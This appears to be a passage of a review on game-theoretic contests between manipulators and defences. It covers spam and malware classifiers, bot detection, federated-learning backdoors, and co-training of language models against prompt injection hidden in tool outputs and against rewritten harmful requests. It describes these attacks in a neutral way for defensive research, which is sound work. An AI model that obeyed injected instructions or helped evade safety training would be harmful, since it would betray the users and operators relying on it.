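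*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies games in which one player knows a secret that changes at random over time. If that player reveals nothing, the operator's estimate of the secret drifts back towards the long-run average. The informed player's best strategy can then be to stay silent while the estimate is in some ranges and disclose information in others, where silence would give a low payoff. A manipulator who behaves this way would alternate between quiet and revealing periods, even though its aims never change.

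The results also depend on how the players add up their payoffs across rounds. Aumann and Maschler used the long-run average. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that for a broader class of payoffs, the concavification is still the most that the informed player can guarantee. But in some games that don't use the long-run average, the uninformed player cannot keep the informed player's payoff down to that amount, so the game has no single value.

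### A classifier that estimates its opponent

An operator can also respond to hidden information by estimating it. *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) proposes a method called a Repeated Bayesian Sequential Game. The learner has several classifiers, each hardened by training on data altered to a different degree. Hardened classifiers resist manipulation better but cost more. The learner does not know whether the next query is clean or altered.

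It therefore keeps an estimate $p(\theta)$ of how often each strength of alteration $\theta$ occurs, with 0 for clean data. If $v_j(\theta)$ is the value of a correct answer from classifier $j$ and $c_j$ is the cost of using it, the learner prefers the classifier with the highest

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\bigl[P(j\text{ is correct}\mid\theta)\,v_j(\theta)-c_j\bigr].$$

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on Yelp reviews that a classifier had to label as positive or negative. The simulated manipulator replaced one, two or three characters. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers used on their own, one trained on unaltered reviews, one on reviews with one replaced character and one on reviews with two. The last column shows the accuracy of the game-based method under one of its two rules for exploring moves.

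| Reviews | No hardening | One character | Two characters | Chosen by the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| One character replaced | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Two replaced | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Three replaced | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

The method was 0.7 to 2.8 points less accurate than the most hardened classifier in every row. But it often used classifiers that required fewer resources, and Dasgupta and colleagues report that its overall payoff was higher. It did not always match the classifier to the attack. When nearly all the reviews had one replaced character, this version of the method used the classifier trained on such reviews least often, in 24 per cent of cases.

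The learner forms its estimate through self-play, by playing practice games against a simulated manipulator. In each game it explores a tree of possible moves, then updates its estimate either by counting how often each strength of alteration followed each classifier or by applying Bayes' rule. The estimate came within about 5 per cent of the true frequencies after around six practice games. A deployed filter would face a harder task, because the simulated manipulator drew its alterations from the true frequencies and the learner could count them by strength, whereas real queries are not labelled with their strength.

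Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real manipulator might send weak attacks slowly to mislead the learner. A simplified version of their example shows how this could help the manipulator. Suppose the learner gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses 0.02 points each time it uses the hardened classifier, which was trained on reviews with two replaced characters. Using the unhardened classifier loses no points. With the accuracies in the table, the learner should switch to the hardened classifier once about 44 per cent of queries have two replaced characters. If 43 per cent do, the learner keeps the unhardened classifier, which makes about 9.9 errors on altered reviews per 100 queries. If the manipulator raises the share to half, the learner switches and makes only about 9.2. A manipulator who cannot send more than half of the queries therefore causes the most errors by staying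 just below the learner's threshold.

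## Can multi-agent reinforcement learning find these equilibria?

For games too large to solve by hand, researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each player is a program that plays many simulated rounds and changes its strategy to earn more reward. The strategy, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in what the player observes and outputs a probability for each action.

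### What each side observes, does and earns

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) simulates state-linked groups whose social-media accounts pose as ordinary users. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf, while a manipulator hides instructions in the text the tools return. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) defends federated learning against participants who send harmful updates to the server.

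| | Social-media accounts | Tool-using language models | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator observes | The account's history and whether the detector is still watching | The model's visible actions and its own earlier attempts | The shared model and which participants it controls |
| Manipulator chooses | The emotion, type and timing of each post | The text in certain places that the model will read | The updates its participants send |
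| Manipulator earns | 1 if the detector clears the account, −1 if it flags it | 1 if the attack succeeds, at most 0.05 if it fails | More as the shared model does worse, or misbehaves as intended |
| Defender observes | The account's history | The task and the returned text | The shared model |
| Defender chooses | Wait, flag or clear | A message or a use of a tool | How to combine the updates and clean the model |
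| Defender earns | 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for a miss, minus a small cost for waiting | 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, −1 if the attack succeeds | More as the shared model's loss falls |

The manipulator often knows more than the defender. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the federated-learning work, only the manipulator knows which participants are malicious. The players' rewards also need not be exact opposites. When a social-media account escapes detection, the manipulator gains 1 but the detector loses 2.

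Most of these programs learn by policy gradient. The program plays a batch of rounds, compares the reward that followed each action with an estimate of the expected reward, and raises the probability of actions that earned more than the estimate. This works well against a fixed opponent but less reliably when the opponent is also learning.

### Why two learners can circle

The game of texts and links is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Let $x$ be the spammer's probability of disguising text minus ½, and $y$ the filter's probability of inspecting text minus ½. The probability that spam gets through is then

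$$\tfrac12+2xy.$$

The spammer wants to raise this number and the filter wants to lower it. If both follow their own gradient with step size $\eta$, each step changes the probabilities to

$$x'=x+2\eta y,\qquad y'=y-2\eta x.$$

The two strategies circle the equilibrium, as they did when each side switched to its best response. Each step improves a side's result against its opponent's current strategy. But the squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, grows by a factor of $1+4\eta^2$ at every step, so the path spirals outwards.

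With a step size of 0.05, one lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the centre by 37 per cent. If the spammer starts by disguising text 60 per cent of the time and the filter starts by choosing each of its two options half the time, one of their probabilities reaches 0 or 1 during the sixth lap. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but even with infinitely small steps the path is a circle around the centre and never reaches it.

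The average of the strategies over a lap is close to the equilibrium, even though the current strategies are not. An operator could therefore save copies of the filter during training and use one at random for each message. Averaging the weights of two neural networks would not have the same effect, because the resulting network may behave like neither of them.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses its best response to the average of the opponent's past actions. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that the averages converge to an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

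In the game of texts and links, suppose both sides start with text and choose text whenever their two options are equally good. The averages then develop as follows:

| Rounds played | Spammer has disguised text | Filter has inspected text | Exploitability of both averages, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 55% | 52% | 0.07 |

After 100 rounds, a spammer who always disguised text would get 52 per cent of its messages past the filter's average strategy. A filter that always inspected links would let through 45 per cent of the messages sent under the spammer's average strategy. The difference, 0.07, is the total exploitability. In this example it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to about 0.007 takes 10,000 rounds.

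For neural networks, fictitious self-play approximates this by training each side partly against saved copies of earlier opponents. Tian and Rizoiu use this method. In each round of training, the manipulator faces either the current detector or, with a fixed probability, one drawn at random from all the saved detectors. The detector likewise trains against both old and new manipulators, which makes it less likely to lose the ability to detect a strategy that the current manipulator has stopped using.

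### Double oracle and response oracles

Fictitious play gives equal weight to every past strategy, including bad ones from early rounds. The double oracle method instead keeps a short list of strategies for each side and solves the game exactly for those lists. It then looks for each side's best response in the full game, adds it to that side's list and repeats. If neither side has a better response outside its list, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game.

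Suppose a spammer can use one of five disguises, A to E, and the filter can check each message for only one of them. If the filter checks for the wrong one, the spammer gains 10, 8, 3, 2 or 1 for A to E respectively, and the filter loses the same amount. If it checks for the right one, both get 0. Both lists start with only E, the least valuable disguise.

| Step | Spammer's list | Filter's list | Spammer's payoff in the small game | Addition |
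|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | 0 | Spammer adds A |
| 2 | A, E | E | 10 | Filter adds A |
| 3 | A, E | A, E | 0.91 | Spammer adds B |
| 4 | A, B, E | A, E | 8 | Filter adds B |
| 5 | A, B, E | A, B, E | 4.44 | None |

At the equilibrium, the filter checks for A about 56 per cent of the time and for B the rest. The spammer earns 4.44 from either, which is more than C or D could earn, so the method never has to add them. The same five steps would solve a game with a thousand more disguises worth less than 4.44 each. But in the worst case, the lists grow until they contain every strategy.

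Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this to games with too many strategies to list. Each side has a population of trained policies. The method plays every policy against every opposing one, records the average results in a table and solves the small game that the table defines. It then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the solution, adds it to the population and updates the table. If it instead draws opponents from the whole population with equal probability, it becomes a form of fictitious play.

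Each addition requires a full training run, and two populations of 20 need 400 pairings. The stopping rule is also weaker than in the five-disguise game, where searching through all the disguises proves that nobody can do better, because a training run can miss an improvement that exists.

### Leader-follower training

Another remedy is to copy the order of moves in a Stackelberg game. An inner loop trains the manipulator until it is close to its best response to the current classifier. The classifier then takes one small step, and the inner loop runs again. This stops the circling in the game of texts and links. If the filter inspects text more than half the time, a fully trained spammer always disguises text, so the filter's next step moves its rate of inspecting text back towards one half.

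Algorithms often treat the manipulator's response as fixed when calculating the classifier's step. This shortcut works in zero-sum games because, at a best response, a small change in the manipulator's strategy has almost no effect on its own payoff, and therefore almost none on the classifier's.

In general-sum games, the shortcut can lose the benefit of leading. In the attack-or-defend game, the manipulator stops attacking once the defence rate passes 0.75. With the manipulator's response held fixed, the operator's payoff rises by 6 per unit of defence when the rate is below 0.75 and falls by 2 per unit when it is above. With a step size of 0.005, the operator therefore raises the rate by 0.03 after an attack and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. The rate is then below 0.75 in one round out of four, and the operator's average payoff is about −2.5, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. It could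 get about −1.5 by committing to a rate just above 0.75.

### How to estimate exploitability

For large games, the usual test is to freeze one side's policy and train a new opponent against it. If a detector misses 15 per cent of the accounts it trained against and a new manipulator raises this to 25 per cent, a manipulator can gain at least 10 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This is only a lower bound on the detector's exploitability, which may be much higher because training may not have found the best possible manipulator.

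The gap can be large, as in step 3 of the five-disguise game, where the filter checks only for A and E. A spammer program that tries only those two disguises earns 0.91 and finds no way to improve, but it would earn 8 with B.

Longer training, several random starts and different search methods either raise the lower bound or give more reason to trust a low one. A test of equilibrium must also measure how much the defender could gain by changing its policy against the trained manipulators. Results against a fixed collection of attacks measure only robustness to that collection.

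### The meta-Stackelberg defence

Li and colleagues use leader-follower training to prepare a server for several kinds of manipulator. They model federated learning as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, in which the shared model is the state and the server leads by committing to a policy. The game is Bayesian because the server does not know the manipulator's type (its aim, method and settings) and has only a probability for each type. Some manipulators try to ruin the shared model, while others try to plant a backdoor.

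The standard solution is the policy with the best average result when every type gives its best response. But that policy stays the same throughout training, even though the manipulator's updates gradually reveal its type. Li and colleagues therefore look for a starting policy that will do best after it has adapted. If $\theta$ stands for the defender's weights, $Q$ for the probabilities of the types $\xi$, $\tau$ for a record of play and $J_D$ for the defender's expected reward, the defender solves

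$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[J_D\bigl(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\,\phi_\xi^*,\,\xi\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The term with $\eta$ is one step of learning from the record, and $\phi_\xi^*$ is the best response of type $\xi$ to the adapted policy. Li and colleagues call the solution a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium.

The best policy to adapt from can be very different from the best fixed policy. Suppose a defence has one setting $s$, and two attacks are equally likely. One causes a loss of $4s^2$ and the other a loss of $(1-s)^2$. The best fixed setting is 0.2, with an average loss of 0.40. If the defender can take one gradient step of size 0.1 after seeing which attack it faces, the average loss after the step is 0.208 starting from 0.2, but only 0.064 starting from 0.8. The step corrects most of the error against the first attack but little against the second, so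 the defender should start close to the best setting for the second.

Since solving the game during real training would take too long, the server first trains its policy in a simulator. It cannot see the participants' data, so it uses a generative model to produce more images for the simulator from the 100 or 200 it holds. In each iteration, the algorithm draws several attack types, adapts the policy to each one, trains the simulated manipulators against the adapted policies and then updates the starting policy. The policy controls only three numbers, which adjust existing defences.

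During real training, the server adapts the policy for a limited period, such as 100 of 1,000 rounds, and estimates its rewards from the generated data. Li and colleagues report that neither pre-training nor online adaptation was enough alone.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, where the slopes of the payoffs imply that neither side would gain more than $\varepsilon$ from a limited change to its weights. The number of iterations grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the number of samples in each iteration to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many iterations with 10,000 times as many samples in each, or a million times as many samples overall.

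Even when the slope is small, the defender may have found only a local maximum, a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The proof also assumes that when one side's reward rises, the other's falls in proportion. This holds when the manipulator's only aim is to raise the shared model's loss. It does not always hold for backdoors, because the defender's reward depends on how well the model handles ordinary images, and a backdoor can leave that unchanged. As in the attack-or-defend game, the defender's step may then be wrong if it ignores how the manipulator's response will change.

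Another assumption, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ensures that the simulated manipulator's training cannot stall before reaching a best response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition lacks theoretical justification here and cite experimental evidence for it. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, but the experiments used a version based on a method called Reptile, which omits them and takes less computation.

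Li and colleagues give a bound for attacks that were not in the simulator, based on how differently the new attack behaves over the whole of training. The bound is unlikely to help much in practice. If a new attack does something unfamiliar in just 1 per cent of rounds, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 500 rounds. The bound's measure of difference is then close to its maximum, so the bound allows nearly any result.

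### What the federated-learning experiments measured

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and 100 participants, 5 to 20 of whom were malicious in a single attack. Each cell of the table shows the model's accuracy, then how often the backdoor worked, both in per cent. The hand-tuned defence combines two existing methods.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Hand-tuned defence | Pre-trained and adapted policy |
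|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| General damage | 14 / 3 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70 / 78 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| General damage and distributed backdoor | 11 / 18 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

The learned policy did much better than the hand-tuned defence against the distributed backdoor, especially when that attack was combined with another. However, these results come from a simpler version of the method that trains only against fixed attacks, and its pre-training included every attack in the table. The results therefore show robustness to known opponents but do not test whether the method finds an equilibrium.

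Li and colleagues tested the full leader-follower version separately. It adapted quickly to manipulators trained by reinforcement learning, while the simpler version adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed on CIFAR-10. The full version also did well against one fixed attack not included in its pre-training.

The closest test of exploitability used a backdoor manipulator that had trained against the pre-trained policy before the real training began. When the server did not know what would trigger the backdoor, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. The server defended better when it also tried to infer the participants' data and the trigger from their updates. But federated learning is meant to keep those data private, so Li and colleagues blurred what the server recovered.

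### Malware and its detectors

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026), the classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a file is malicious. The manipulator is an existing automated tool that learns which changes help a malicious file evade detection without stopping it from running. The paper describes the contest as a two-level problem, like Brückner and Scheffer's. After each round of attacks, the classifier is retrained on the original files and all the files altered so far, and the tool then attacks the new classifier.

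The procedure is close to fictitious play only on the classifier's side, because the tool always attacks the latest classifier rather than a mixture of past ones. The table shows the percentage of malicious test files that evaded detection.

| Malware family | No retraining on altered files | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.4 | 45.3 | 1.9 |
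| DCRat | 96.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

For DCRat, retraining once barely helped. The tool produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before it stopped finding any. For Strab, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 in successive rounds. The rise from 25 to 99 shows that a drop in successful attacks does not prove the contest is over.

Jurečková and colleagues interpret the final results as an approximate Nash equilibrium and say that exploitability is zero for Mokes and DCRat. They tested the final classifiers against new attacks, using files kept out of training, but generated those attacks with the same tool that produced the training attacks. A different tool might find changes that this one never tries.

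The test sets were also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 48 malicious files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. Even if none of 48 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The paper also reports that the average number of attempts per successful evasion rose a hundredfold for Strab, to 3,118, but the percentages imply that only one file evaded detection.

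### Social-media accounts over ten games

Tian and Rizoiu use data from 20 campaigns that Twitter had taken down, 12 for training and 8 for testing. Their simulated accounts start as copies of recorded behaviour, either unchanged or further trained to attract reactions or to evade a fixed detector. From each of these three starting points, an account then pursues evasion, reactions or both, which makes nine games. In a tenth game, the account keeps copying recorded behaviour and only the detector learns.

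In each game, the account and the detector take turns training. Every resulting account then plays against every detector. An account's difficulty is the average rate at which the detectors miss it. Finally, one new detector trains against the easiest account, with harder ones added progressively.

The table gives each detector's F1 score on accounts that had adapted. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and missed accounts and false alarms both lower it.

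| What the detector trained on | Accounts that began as plain copies | Accounts pre-trained for reactions | Accounts pre-trained for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Plain copies that adapted | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Accounts pre-trained for reactions | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Accounts pre-trained for evasion | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accounts from all ten games | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

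Each detector trained against one kind of opponent outperformed the other specialised detectors against that kind. Training against varied opponents helped, and the order of training also mattered. On campaigns by groups absent from its training, the detector scored 0.81 when training went from easy to hard, 0.74 in random order and 0.67 from hard to easy. The detector trained only on recorded campaigns scored 0.62. The best existing method, which also uses links between accounts, scored 0.79, slightly below the easy-to-hard result.

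Accounts that tried only to attract reactions became easier to detect, because they learned the rapid, emotional reposting that the detector already associated with past campaigns. A fixed detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92 as the accounts trained. In this general-sum game, pursuing one of the manipulator's aims can help the detector.

Tian and Rizoiu estimated one side of exploitability. They froze each detector and trained new evasive accounts against it for 100 rounds of updates. The detector trained on all ten games missed 18 to 23 per cent of these accounts, the lowest rate among the detectors compared. These figures are lower bounds, since a manipulator with more time or a wider choice of actions might do better. In the main test, the same detector had missed 15 per cent of the adaptive accounts, though some of those were not trying to evade it.

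The results also depended on where training started. Accounts pre-trained for reactions and accounts pre-trained for evasion received the same reward in their evasion games, but the first group raised its survival rate against a common fixed detector by 25 percentage points and the second by 32. The two groups played against different detectors during training, so this does not prove that either failed to find a best response. But a stable result from one starting point is weak evidence of an equilibrium if another starting point leads to a different result.

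### Co-training language models

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of language models to solve problems while other models rewrite harmful requests to get past the teams' safety training. The paper writes the goal as a zero-sum contest over the difference between the two sides' rewards, but the actual rewards don't fit this form. Defenders also earn reward for correct answers, and attackers neither gain nor lose when a defender gets a problem wrong.

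The tests used three existing types of attack on teams with three patterns of communication. Attacks on the trained teams succeeded in at most 17.7 per cent of cases, compared with up to 42.6 per cent for the same base models without safety training or another defence. Training against attackers that kept learning, rather than against a fixed set of prompts, lowered the success rate by 12 per cent for one type of attack but only slightly for the other two.

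These figures do not measure exploitability because the test attacks were not trained against the final defenders. Pan and colleagues point out that the attackers' prompts became more varied as the defenders became more robust, and suggest that the variety caused the gain in robustness. But variety and robustness could both have increased simply because training continued.

Zhang and colleagues let the manipulator adjust its hidden text during a task, after seeing how the language model responded to earlier attempts. Both sides train against current and past opponents. In a further stage, the defender learns to imitate examples in which stronger language models finished tasks safely under attack. The table shows the results on 1,187 test cases, averaged over three evaluation runs.

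| Training | Attack succeeds | Task finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Defender only, against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Both sides, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Both sides, current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Reinforcement learning on both sides reduced the success rate of attacks by about 15 percentage points, and imitation reduced it by about another 25. Co-training also helped the imitation stage by supplying the starting defender and the attackers that the stronger models faced. In controlled comparisons, the starting defender and the attackers each improved the result, and using both worked best.

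Reinforcement learning probably did not bring the defender close to the best available policy. Attackers still beat it in a quarter of cases, and the same model did far better after learning from examples by imitation. The 0.2 per cent figure measures robustness to one adaptive opponent, because every defender in the table faced the same attacker with frozen weights. That attacker could change its text within a task, but it was not retrained against each defender.

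### When the data behind the equilibrium are false

All these methods assume that the recorded or simulated payoffs are correct. In 2023, Young Wu, Jeremy McMahan and colleagues examined what happens if a manipulator alters them. In their model, two players learn a zero-sum Markov game from a fixed dataset of past play. The manipulator changes the recorded rewards so that its chosen pair of strategies appears to be the only Nash equilibrium.

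The players cannot know the payoffs exactly from limited data, so they consider a range of plausible games. Wu and colleagues show that the attack is certain to work if and only if the chosen pair is the unique equilibrium of every game in that range. Both this range and the set of games with the required equilibrium have flat boundaries, so the manipulator can find the smallest alteration by linear programming.

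The game of texts and links gives a simple example. Suppose the log contains 100 rounds for each of the four combinations of choices, with a 1 if the spam got through and a 0 if not. The true averages are on the left and the altered ones on the right:

| | Inspect text | Inspect links | Inspect text (altered) | Inspect links (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise text | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
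| Disguise links | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The manipulator has changed 101 of the 400 records. In the altered game, the only equilibrium is for the spammer to disguise text and the filter to inspect text. An operator who trusts the log will always inspect text and expect 1 per cent of the spam to get through. In reality, a spammer who disguises text will get all the spam through, compared with half against the coin toss.

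Allowing for uncertainty only slightly increases the number of records the manipulator has to alter. If the operator accepts that each average could be wrong by up to 0.1, the manipulator has to create wider gaps, for instance by changing 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.21 and 0.42. This raises the number of altered records from 101 to 121.

An exploitability test that uses the same altered log would not reveal the problem, because the false strategies are an equilibrium of the altered game. The operator would have to test them in new rounds whose outcomes the manipulator cannot alter. Records can also be misleading without tampering. Tian and Rizoiu's simulated accounts begin as copies of campaigns that Twitter caught, so behaviour that has always escaped detection may be missing from the games.
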